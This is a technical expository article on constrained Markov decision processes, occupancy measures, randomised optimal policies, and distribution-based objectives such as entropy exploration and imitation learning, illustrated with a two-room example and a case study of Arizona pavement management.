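# Constrained Markov decision processes and objectives on state-visitation distributions

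## Policies, visitation frequencies and summed reward

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making in which an agent maximises an expected sum of rewards while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed limits. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has no such limits. The constrained version is useful to engineers when a single number does not capture everything they want. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of an autonomous car, whose software has to balance safety against efficiency and comfort. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) analyses in detail a sensor with little energy to spare, which has to keep a distant receiver's estimate accurate without transmitting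 at every step.

Limits on cost belong to a wider class of goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Summed reward is the simplest of these goals because it is a linear function of those frequencies, while goals such as covering all states evenly or matching an expert's behaviour are nonlinear.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ. The sets of states and actions are finite unless the text says otherwise. A Markov reward r assigns each state-action pair a number r(s,a) that does not depend on history, time or policy.

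Runs have no last step, so a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. The agent's objective is then the expected discounted reward,

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The main alternative is the long-run average reward per step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of both.

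A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is history-dependent, meaning that its action probabilities may depend on everything that has happened in the run so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it may randomise there. With ten states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic stationary policies but a continuum of stochastic ones. In a mixture of policies, the agent randomises over policies only once, drawing one at the start of a run and following it throughout.

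The two-room example is a very small environment that illustrates most of what follows. From a start state, the agent goes left or right and then stays in that room forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Each step in the left room gives reward 1 and cost 1, while the start state and each step in the right room give reward 0 and cost 0. The agent makes only one real decision, so a single number p, the probability of going left, describes every stationary policy.

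### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1, so d is a probability distribution over pairs. Cevher's lecture notes (2025) call d the normalised discounted visitation frequency. If a run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then d(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last pair of the run. Some authors leave out the factor, which only rescales the entries. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) omits it, so its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

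In the two-room example the agent is in the start state at step 0 only, and that step has weight 0.1. All later steps together have weight 0.9, and the agent spends them in whichever room it chose. Writing d(s) for the total over actions in state s, the occupancies are

d(start) = 0.1, d(left) = 0.9p, d(right) = 0.9(1 − p).

The start state's 0.1 divides between its two actions into 0.1p for going left and 0.1(1 − p) for going right.

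Expected reward follows directly from these numbers. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times r(s,a). Since r(s,a) does not change with time or history, one can swap the order of the two sums and take it outside the sum over time. What remains inside is the occupancy measure:

(1 − γ) V = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), summed over all pairs.

The right-hand side is the inner product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected reward under every Markov reward, even if they choose actions in different ways. In the two-room example, the inner product is 0.9p, so V = 9p. The same calculation gives a normalised expected cost of 0.9p.

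Using occupancy measures instead of policies as the variables also simplifies the problem. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. As Wu and colleagues point out, it is generally nonlinear in the policy, because an action taken now changes which states come later. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) therefore state the reinforcement learning problem as a search for the achievable occupancy measure with the largest inner product with r.

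### The occupancy polytope

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is achievable. An agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there, and the flow equations express this as bookkeeping, with one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′), with the last sum over all pairs (s′,a′).

The left-hand side is the time spent in s. The right-hand side adds the contribution from starting in s to the discounted flow into s from every state-action pair that can lead there. For the left room, the equation is 0.9p = 0.9 × (0.1p + 0.9p), which holds. Summing the equations over all states shows that the entries of d must sum to 1, so no separate condition is needed.

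These linear equations, together with the requirement that no entry is negative, define a bounded region with flat sides called the occupancy polytope. In the two-room example it is a line segment, with p = 0 at one end and p = 1 at the other. Maximising a fixed reward over the polytope is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear. Cevher counts one variable and one non-negativity condition for each state-action pair, and one equation for each state. *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, an early paper on controlled systems with finitely many states, used linear programming to derive optimal rules.

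In the long-run average version, the occupancy measure is a limit of visitation frequencies, and for some history-dependent policies this limit does not exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) restricts the definition to policies for which the limit exists. Luo and Pappas instead use every limit of a subsequence of the frequencies. They also assume that the environment is unichain, meaning that each stationary policy has a single set of recurring states that the agent eventually reaches from any starting state, so the equations do not depend on where the agent starts. The two-room example violates this assumption because the first move determines everything after it. Discounting avoids this difficulty.

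### From frequencies back to a policy

Given an occupancy measure, one can read off a stationary policy that produces it. In each state, the probability of an action is that action's share of the time spent there:

π(a | s) = d(s,a) / d(s).

If d(s) = 0, the agent never visits s, so the policy can choose actions there in any way. Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary policy produces d if and only if it has this form. In the two-room example, the ratio at the start is 0.1p / 0.1 = p, as expected.

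The formula also applies to the occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy, and the stationary policy it gives has the same occupancy measure as the original. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the full proof. The proof begins by letting d be the occupancy measure of an arbitrary policy and defining a stationary policy π′ by the ratio.

1. The measure d satisfies the flow equations. Whatever made the agent choose action a′ in state s′, the environment's next move depends only on that pair.
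2. By the definition of π′, one can replace d(s′,a′) in those equations by d(s′) π′(a′ | s′). What is left is a linear system in the state frequencies d(s) alone, with the transition probabilities that π′ induces.
3. The state frequencies of π′ itself solve the same system. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution, so the two sets of state frequencies are equal. Multiplying by π′(a | s) extends the equality to pairs.

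The same steps work for any nonnegative point that satisfies the flow equations, so the polytope is exactly the set of achievable occupancy measures. For expected discounted reward, and for any other objective that depends only on the occupancy measure, policies with memory do no better than memoryless ones.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, extend the theorem to infinite state and action spaces and to undiscounted problems, under a mild condition on the occupancy measure. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved even the finite discounted case. This seems to be an oversight, since *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof of the discounted case. Derman and Strauch had also studied memoryless rules for finite systems in *A Note on Memoryless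 Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (1966).

In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a stationary policy exactly matches the expected discounted visits of a non-stationary policy but produces different runs. There is one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop", and "stop" ends the run. The original policy continues n times and then stops. With n = 2 and γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for "continue" and 0.81 for "stop", so the matching stationary policy continues with probability 1.9 / 2.71, or about 0.70. Every run of the original policy takes three actions, whereas run length under the stationary policy is random and about a third of runs last longer than three actions. The occupancy measure is an average over runs, so it does not determine what happens in any one of them.

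The theorem also covers mixtures of policies, but the matching stationary policy does not simply average their action probabilities. Suppose that in state A the agent can stay or move to B, and that B has no exit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always stays spends all its discounted time in A, while one that moves at once spends 0.1 of it there. An even mixture of the two spends 0.55 in A, with 0.5 on staying and 0.05 on moving. The matching stationary policy therefore stays with probability 0.5 / 0.55 = 10/11. Flipping a fair coin at every step would keep the agent in A for only about 0.18 of the time. Averaging fails because the two policies spend different amounts of time in A, where they disagree. Luo and Pappas give the corresponding formula for average costs.

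The runs differ here too, since half of the mixture's runs never leave A, whereas the stationary policy eventually leaves with probability 1. To reproduce the mixture's runs, the agent needs memory. It can toss a coin at the first step and, if it stays in A, stay there for good. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved that such a rule exists for any random choice of policy made at the start, and concluded that initial randomisation adds nothing new.

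### Why a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimum

A corner of a polytope is a point that does not lie between two other points of it. Wu and colleagues show that the corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To see that every deterministic policy gives a corner, suppose that its occupancy measure lay between two other points of the polytope, d₁ and d₂. The measure is zero for every action that the policy never takes, and since no entry can be negative, d₁ and d₂ must be zero there too. Any policy that produces d₁ or d₂ then takes the same actions from the same start, so d₁ and d₂ both equal the original measure.

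For the other half, Wu and colleagues rely on the known fact that every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy. Their argument is sound, but it would be circular to then derive that fact from the corners. A direct argument doesn't need the fact. If a stationary policy randomises between actions a and b in some state s that it reaches, we can define two variants that differ from it only in s, where one always takes a and the other always takes b. Both still reach s, because the action taken there cannot affect the first arrival. Along the straight line from the occupancy measure of the b variant to that of the a variant, the recovered policy stays the same outside s, and its probability of taking a in s rises continuously from 0 to 1. At some point this probability equals the original one, and that point is the original policy's occupancy measure. It lies between two others, so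 it is not a corner. With more than two actions, we can split off one action from the rest and repeat the step. Every occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average of those of deterministic policies.

Under a fixed reward, the value of a point between two others is a weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the larger. At each split, at least one of the two variants therefore does at least as well as the policy being split. Keeping that variant each time leads, after finitely many splits, to a deterministic policy that does at least as well as the original. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later states, gives a stronger result. Belomestny and colleagues define an optimal policy as one with the highest value from every starting state at once, and a deterministic stationary policy of this kind always exists.

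In the two-room example, the normalised reward 0.9p is largest at p = 1, so the best policy always goes left. If the right room also gave a reward of 1, the total would be 0.9 for every p, and choosing by coin toss would be as good as always choosing the same room. Under a fixed reward, a stochastic policy can tie for best, but its occupancy measure can be the unique optimum only if some deterministic policy has the same occupancy measure.

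### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues trace the wording to Sutton in 2004 in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, while Abel, Precup and colleagues credit both Sutton and Michael Littman in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

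The hypothesis does not specify what the reward signal may depend on. If the signal must be a Markov reward on the states as given, the hypothesis implies that every objective that counts as a goal is linear in the occupancy measure, and that some deterministic policy is optimal for it. In the two-room example, a goal satisfied only by values of p strictly between 0 and 1 would be a counterexample.

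## Limits on expected cost, and why the best policy may have to randomise

A limit on expected cost can produce such a goal. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds n cost functions c₁, …, cₙ to the reward r and requires the expected value of each cost cᵢ to stay at or below a limit bᵢ. Like the reward, each cost function assigns a fixed number to every state-action pair. The agent may use any policy, including one with memory. A minimum requirement, such as a success rate that a robot must maintain, can be written in the same form by reversing the sign.

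### The constrained problem as a linear program

If the reward and all the costs share one discount factor, a single occupancy measure determines all their expected values. The CMDP then becomes a search over the occupancy polytope:

maximise Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

subject to Σ cᵢ(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

The limits apply to normalised cost, which is (1 − γ) times the discounted total. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.45 allows a discounted total of up to 4.5. The objective, the flow equations and the limits are all linear in d, so a standard solver can find an optimal d. This gives a stationary policy as before, and policies that use memory still do no better.

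The limits may also be impossible to meet. With one limit, this is easy to check by ignoring the reward, finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, and comparing that cost with the limit. With several limits, each may be achievable alone even though no policy meets them all, so we have to check whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that an algorithm can do this in polynomial time if the problem is well-conditioned, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the numbers don't change the answer.

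Suppose the limit in the two-room example is 0.45. Normalised reward and normalised cost both equal 0.9p, where p is the probability of going left, so the limit requires p ≤ 1/2. The optimum is p = 1/2, with a normalised reward of 0.45. There are only two deterministic policies. Always going left has a cost of 0.9, which exceeds the limit, so the best feasible deterministic policy is always going right, which has zero cost and zero reward. If the limit were 0.89, the best stochastic policy would have a reward of 0.89 and the best deterministic one would still have a reward of 0. The same post points out that requiring a deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

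The coin toss meets the limit only on average. Half of the runs go left and cost 0.9, and the other half cost 0, so this policy would violate a limit that has to hold in every run.

### New corners on the polytope

A linear objective on a bounded region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. Without cost limits, every corner of the occupancy polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. A cost limit makes a flat cut through the polytope and removes everything on one side. Some of the old corners remain, and new ones appear on the cut. In the two-room example, the limit removes the part of the line segment beyond p = 1/2, so p = 1/2 becomes a corner.

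In a larger polytope, a single cut creates new corners where it crosses an edge. Luo and Pappas describe these edges for average costs in unichain environments. The deterministic policies at the two ends of an edge differ in exactly one state, and a stationary policy can reach any point between them by randomising only in that state. In their sensor problem, the relevant corners are threshold policies. If an energy limit falls between the consumption of two neighbouring threshold policies, the sensor has to randomise only in the state where the two policies differ.

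### How much randomness n limits require

For discounted problems, counting equations gives a general bound. Let d be an optimal corner of the polytope after the cuts, and suppose it is positive on K state-action pairs across m states.

1. Keep all other pairs at zero. The K positive entries then have to satisfy m flow equations, one for each visited state, and at most n further equations for the limits that hold with equality.
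2. If K were greater than m + n, there would be more unknowns than equations. One could then move d slightly in some direction, and equally far in the opposite direction, without violating any of them. For a small enough move, positive entries stay positive and slack limits stay slack.
3. The point d would then lie midway between two feasible points, which is impossible for a corner. Therefore K ≤ m + n.

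A deterministic policy uses one action in each visited state, or m pairs in total. Some optimal policy therefore uses at most n more pairs than a deterministic policy, and it randomises in at most n states. In the two-room example, m = 3 and n = 1, and the optimum uses four pairs, the most the bound allows. With a million states and two limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most two states.

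Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs, which has a section titled "Number of Randomizations", is the usual reference for this bound, but versions of the result appeared earlier. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that K limits on long-run average cost never require randomisation in more than K states of a finite unichain environment. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves the discounted version for countably many states, where K limits require at most K more actions than a deterministic policy uses.

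A policy that randomises in one state may still do so every time it returns there, perhaps infinitely often in a run. The 1996 paper also proves that there is a second type of optimal policy, which may randomise and depend on the step number up to some step, but is stationary and deterministic from then on. Randomisation and time dependence each add at most M actions in total, so the number of limits also bounds the randomness along any one run.

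With a single limit on long-run average cost, the agent doesn't need to randomise. The 1989 paper shows that a round-robin policy, which cycles through its choices in a fixed order, is optimal. For example, a machine might run fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0 and cost 0. Under an average cost limit of 1/2, alternating between the two speeds is optimal, and every run meets the limit. Alternating doesn't help in the two-room example because the agent chooses only once.

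Another option is to randomise once, at the start, by drawing one policy from a mixture of deterministic policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study processes in which every run eventually ends. This covers discounting, which amounts to ending runs at random. They prove that a mixture of k + 1 deterministic stationary policies can match any policy's expected totals on k criteria. A CMDP has n + 1 criteria, the reward and the n costs, so n + 2 policies always suffice. An optimal corner needs only n + 1, because it lies on a face of the original polytope with at most n dimensions, and every point of such a face is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of its corners. In the two-room example, the mixture gives equal weight to "always left" and "always right".

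Without discounting, drawing a policy at random once at the start is essential for some goals. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can wait or leave, and leaving is equally likely to take it to a target state or a forbidden one. The agent has to maximise the probability of reaching the target while avoiding the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave in exactly 20% of runs. A stationary policy cannot do this, because if it leaves with any positive probability per step, it eventually leaves with probability 1. Choosing once at the start between waiting forever, with probability 0.8, and leaving at once, with probability 0.2, solves the problem. With discounting, a stationary policy is enough, because late departures count for little and a suitable probability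 of leaving per step gives the right discounted total.

### Dependence on the starting distribution

Under a fixed reward, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. It is also best for any starting distribution μ, because the expected reward from μ is a weighted average of the values of the individual states. With a limit on expected cost, there may be no deterministic policy that is best for every starting distribution.

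*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* demonstrates the failure with two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move to R, and in R it can only stay. The main reward is 0 for staying in L and 1 for moving to R or staying there. A second reward is identical except that moving from L to R earns −1, and its expected value must be at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability of starting in L and q the probability of moving when there. The two expected values are

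main reward: βq + (1 − β)

second reward: −βq + (1 − β).

The main reward grows with q, so the agent should move as often as the requirement on the second reward permits. The best choice is q = (1 − β) / β if β is above 1/2, and q = 1 otherwise. For example, the agent should move with probability 1/4 if β = 0.8, and with probability 1/2 if β = 2/3. If it always starts in L (β = 1), it must never move. No stationary policy is best for all these starting distributions.

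The best action in L changes even though L itself is the same. Runs that start in R earn 1 on the second reward, which offsets the losses of runs that start in L when the two are averaged. The same thing happens in the two-room example. If half of all runs began in the right room, the expected cost would be 0.45p, which never exceeds the limit of 0.45, so the agent could always go left. Deploying that policy where every run begins at the start state would give an expected cost of 0.9, twice the limit. A CMDP solution's guarantee therefore holds only for the starting distribution used to compute it.

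The same dependence appears within a run. Without a cost limit, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, by Bellman's principle of optimality. In the two-room example with p = 1/2, an agent that has gone left incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. If the problem were posed afresh from the left room with the same limit, no policy would be feasible. The original plan still meets its limit because that limit applies to the average over both rooms, as seen from the start. Dynamic programming, which works backwards state by state, therefore no longer solves the problem on the original states.

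### The cost of insisting on determinism

Designers often want deterministic policies anyway. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues give reliability, safety and traceability as reasons in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Besides reducing reward, requiring determinism makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

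A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a directed graph that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is a classic hard problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to turn it into a question about CMDPs:

1. Make each of the graph's N vertices a state and each outgoing edge an action that moves the agent along that edge with certainty. A deterministic policy then selects one outgoing edge per vertex.
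2. Start every run at some vertex s₀. Give reward 1 for each action taken at s₀ and 0 for all others.
3. Under a deterministic policy, the agent either never returns to s₀ or returns every m steps. The discounted total is 1 in the first case and 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵐ) in the second.
4. If the agent does return, it visits m different vertices on the way. Had it visited any other vertex twice before getting back to s₀, it would repeat that loop forever. So m is at most N, and m = N means that the route is a Hamiltonian cycle.
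5. Require the total to be at least 1 / (1 − γᴺ) and also at most that number. Some deterministic policy meets both limits if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

With N = 4 and γ = 1/2, the required total is 16/15. Cycles of length 3, 2 and 1 give 8/7, 4/3 and 2, which are too high, while never returning gives 1, which is too low. If a graph has both a two-step cycle through s₀ and a route that never returns, a random mixture with weight 1/5 on the cycle and 4/5 on the other route gives exactly 16/15, whether or not the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. The problem is therefore hard because randomising is banned, since the linear program with the same two limits is easy to solve.

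NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and small problems remain manageable. A computer can check all 1,024 deterministic policies for a problem with ten states and two actions, but with a hundred states there are about 10³⁰. Allowing randomisation does not always make the problem easy. Feinberg's paper also shows that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard for some constrained problems that combine several discount factors, where a single occupancy measure no longer covers all the criteria.

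A deterministic policy can do as well as a randomised one when the state itself contains enough randomness. Suppose the start state in the two-room example included a sensor reading drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent could go left whenever the reading was below 1/2, which gives p = 1/2 without flipping a coin. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* covers continuous state spaces of this kind, and its topics include deterministic optimal policies.

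In 2025, Montenegro and colleagues presented a method for finding deterministic policies in continuous control problems, where states and actions are real numbers such as positions and forces. They start from a deterministic policy with adjustable parameters and add random noise to its actions or parameters during training so that the agent explores. Their algorithm, C-PG, adjusts the policy together with a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, and the designer switches the noise off before deployment. They prove convergence to the best deterministic policy under a condition called gradient domination, which roughly means that if small adjustments cannot improve a policy, it is already close to the best. This is compatible with Feinberg's result because the condition is strong and hard instances need not satisfy it. The method also cannot recover the reward lost by restricting the agent to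 deterministic policies. In the two-room example, the best feasible deterministic policy would still earn nothing.

Montenegro and colleagues compare C-PG with D-PGPD, an algorithm from Rozada and colleagues (2025) that keeps the policy deterministic even during training. D-PGPD relies on randomness in the environment for exploration, which may not be enough, and it handles only one limit. Its theoretical guarantee requires a number of samples that grows as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires 2¹⁸ (262,144) times as many samples. Montenegro and colleagues call this rate unsatisfactory. Current guarantees for learning deterministic policies under constraints depend on restrictive assumptions or very large samples.

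### Random decisions and shares of a population

The practical case against randomising concerns the people affected. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility, since an engineer can replay the same draws, but they do not help the operator explain to a customer why the draw went against them. The operator can defend the probabilities as the best way to meet the limit, but cannot point to any difference between two customers in the same state that justifies treating them differently.

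When a policy applies to many similar things at once, an agency can treat its probabilities as shares of the population. If the policy is to resurface a cracked road with probability 0.3, and there are 1,000 cracked roads of equal length, the agency can resurface 300 of them without randomising.

Arizona used a model of this kind for its highways. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile network. In a later version, covered in *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a Markov process represented how traffic and weather wore the pavement down and how far various levels of funding could improve it. A linear program then minimised the total cost of keeping the whole network at specified standards. Money is the objective here and road condition is the limit, the reverse of the two-room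 example.

Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, describe such a program, in which the variable w(s,a) is the fraction of the network that is in condition s and receives treatment a in a given year. The fractions sum to 1, spending is a linear function of them, and the transition probabilities turn this year's fractions into next year's. These fractions are an occupancy measure over roads instead of runs, with one set for each year instead of a discounted total. Using fractions also keeps the problem small. If each road can be in one of eight conditions, ten roads have more than a billion (8¹⁰) joint conditions, but the number of fractions does not depend on the number of roads.

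Golabi and colleagues reported that the system saved $14 million in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of Arizona's preservation budget. They forecast another $101 million in savings over the next four years. These are the designers' own figures. One of the three worked for the state's transportation department and another for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, which shared a 1982 management science award with the department for the work. The savings also come from the whole system, so they do not measure what randomised policies contributed. The case does show that a public agency could use such policies on a large scale.

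Shares do not specify which roads get the treatment, so, as Medury and Madanat point out, an agency has to choose them by engineering judgement or with additional software. They had earlier proposed having the program assign each road a definite treatment for the current year and use fractions only for later years, then running it again every year. The solution remains optimal when the budget is the only concern, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal when the location of the work matters. Closing one of several parallel roads leaves drivers a detour, while closing one link in a chain blocks the route. Fractions for future years don't capture this difference because they don't identify individual roads.

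A large population also makes a limit on expected cost more meaningful. If thousands of roads deteriorate independently, actual spending will be close to expected spending. This is less true if a harsh winter damages them all together. A single agent that chooses once, as in the two-room example, has no population to divide, so its cost will be either zero or twice the limit.

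## Exploration, imitation and other goals stated as distributions

A limit on expected cost restricts which occupancy measures the agent can choose but leaves the objective linear. Exploration and imitation have nonlinear objectives. An agent exploring as much of its environment as possible needs to spread its visits evenly, and an agent imitating an expert needs to match the expert's visitation frequencies. In both cases, the value of another visit to a state depends on how often the agent already goes there, which no Markov reward can express.

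Most of these goals are convex objectives. A function of the occupancy measure is convex if its value at a weighted average of two occupancy measures never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at the two. With a convex objective, the agent minimises such a function or, equivalently, maximises a concave one, for which the inequality is reversed. Zahavy and colleagues put exploration, imitation and constrained MDPs in this form. Unlike a linear function, a concave one may have its only maximum away from the corners of the occupancy polytope, and then the best stationary policy has to randomise.

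### Covering the state space

The usual measure of coverage is the entropy of the state occupancy:

H(d) = − Σ d(s) ln d(s), summed over all states.

States with d(s) = 0 contribute nothing. The entropy is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is 0 if the agent spends all its time in one state, and ln N if the agent divides its time equally among N states.

In the two-room example, the occupancies 0.1, 0.9p and 0.9(1 − p) give

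H = 0.325 + 0.9 h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Both deterministic policies have h(p) = 0 and an entropy of 0.325 nats. Entropy peaks at 0.949 nats when p = 1/2. Even coverage of the three states would give ln 3, or 1.099 nats, but no policy can achieve this because the start state always accounts for exactly 0.1 of the time.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, propose that an agent in an environment without rewards learn a policy that visits states as evenly as possible, or more generally one that maximises any given concave function of the visitation frequencies. Their algorithm, a version of the Frank-Wolfe method, comes within any chosen error of the optimum, provided that it can call routines that find near-optimal policies for ordinary rewards and estimate visitation frequencies. For smooth objectives, the number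 of calls does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth where visitation frequencies approach zero, so they optimise a smoothed version, for which the bound on calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

They also tested the method on three simulated control tasks: a car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged walker. The method covered more of the state space than an agent acting at random, which is a weak baseline. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

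Entropy treats all states alike. To match a chosen distribution Q instead, an agent can minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(d‖Q) = Σ d(s) ln(d(s)/Q(s)), which is zero only if d and Q are equal. If Q is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy. Hazan and colleagues also consider the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖d), which can penalise uneven coverage more heavily. For uniform Q in the two-room example, the reverse divergence is 0.201 at p = 1/2 and infinite for both deterministic policies, because each leaves one room unvisited.

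These objectives are concave or convex in the occupancy measure but not necessarily in the policy. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to prove that entropy is not always concave in the policy. The agent starts at a root, turns left or right to one of two middle states, then turns left or right again to one of three end states. Left-right and right-left lead to the same end state. One policy turns left at the root with probability 1/3, always turns left at the left middle state, and turns left or right with equal probability at the right one. It reaches each end state with probability 1/3, and so does its mirror image. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which is less even than under either original policy.

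State entropy is different from the entropy of the action choice, which many reinforcement learning methods add to the reward. As Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, this bonus is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in each state, weighted by the time spent there. Suppose each room in the two-room example has two actions that both leave the agent where it is. An agent that always goes left and then picks between these actions at random never sees the right room, so it has an action entropy of 0.624 but a state entropy of only 0.325. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose a room and then always repeats the same action has an action entropy of 0.069 and a state entropy of 0.949. Action entropy and state entropy add up to the entropy of the occupancy over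 state-action pairs.

A deterministic policy can maximise state entropy only if it visits every state that the agent can reach. If it misses one, shifting a small weight ε towards a policy that visits that state gains entropy of order ε ln(1/ε) from the new state and loses at most order ε elsewhere, so a small enough shift always increases the entropy. Visiting every state is sufficient in some cases but not all. For example, a guard who patrols a ring of rooms in a fixed order spends an equal long-run share of time in each room, which no random policy can improve on. If the goal is the entropy over state-action pairs, the same argument rules out every deterministic policy that visits a state with more than one action. Bagatella and colleagues give the smallest case, one state with two actions, where choosing evenly between the actions gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and a deterministic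 policy gives 0.

### Matching an expert

In imitation learning, the target distribution comes from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng had in mind tasks such as driving, where it is difficult to write down a reward that trades off everything that matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises an unknown weighted sum of known features. For a driver these might include speed and the distance to the car ahead. If φ(s,a) lists the feature values of a state-action pair, the expected features of a policy are

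μ(π) = Σ φ(s,a) d(s,a),

and the learner minimises the squared distance ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖².

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) show why this is enough. If the absolute differences between the two policies' feature vectors add up to at most ε, then their expected rewards differ by at most ε for any weights between −1 and 1. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without knowing what the expert was maximising.

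Suppose an expert in the two-room example goes left 70% of the time. With one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the expected features are the state occupancies, which for the expert are 0.1, 0.63 and 0.27. The squared distance is

(0.9p − 0.63)² + (0.9(1 − p) − 0.27)² = 1.62 (p − 0.7)².

The squared distance is zero only at p = 0.7, so no deterministic policy matches the expert. Always going left gives a squared distance of 0.146, and always going right gives 0.794. A fair coin toss gives 0.065, which is closer to the expert than always going left, even though left is the expert's more frequent choice.

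The optimum is a corner if the expert follows a deterministic stationary policy, or if the features are too coarse to distinguish the expert from one. With a single feature for "in a room", every policy in the example would match the expert perfectly. Each feature to be matched adds one linear equation, so the counting argument for cost limits also applies. With k features, some policy that matches the expert exactly randomises in at most k states.

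An expert's choices can look random when the learner's state leaves out information the expert uses. Suppose the expert goes left on dry days and right on wet ones, but the learner's state doesn't include the weather. The learner observes only that the expert goes left 70% of the time. It can reproduce that frequency exactly and still go left on many wet days.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that feature matching fails to imitate the expert unless the designer happens to choose features that explain the expert's behaviour. They start from a two-stage procedure that first infers a cost function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. They prove that its outcome solves a single problem:

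minimise ψ*(d − d_E) − H(π).

Here d_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) is the entropy of the action choice, and ψ* is a convex function that depends on how the first stage penalises candidate cost functions. Feature matching with an entropy bonus corresponds to one such penalty. With no penalty, the learner has to match d_E exactly. This is impractical with finitely many demonstrations, because the learner could never enter a state-action pair that is missing from them.

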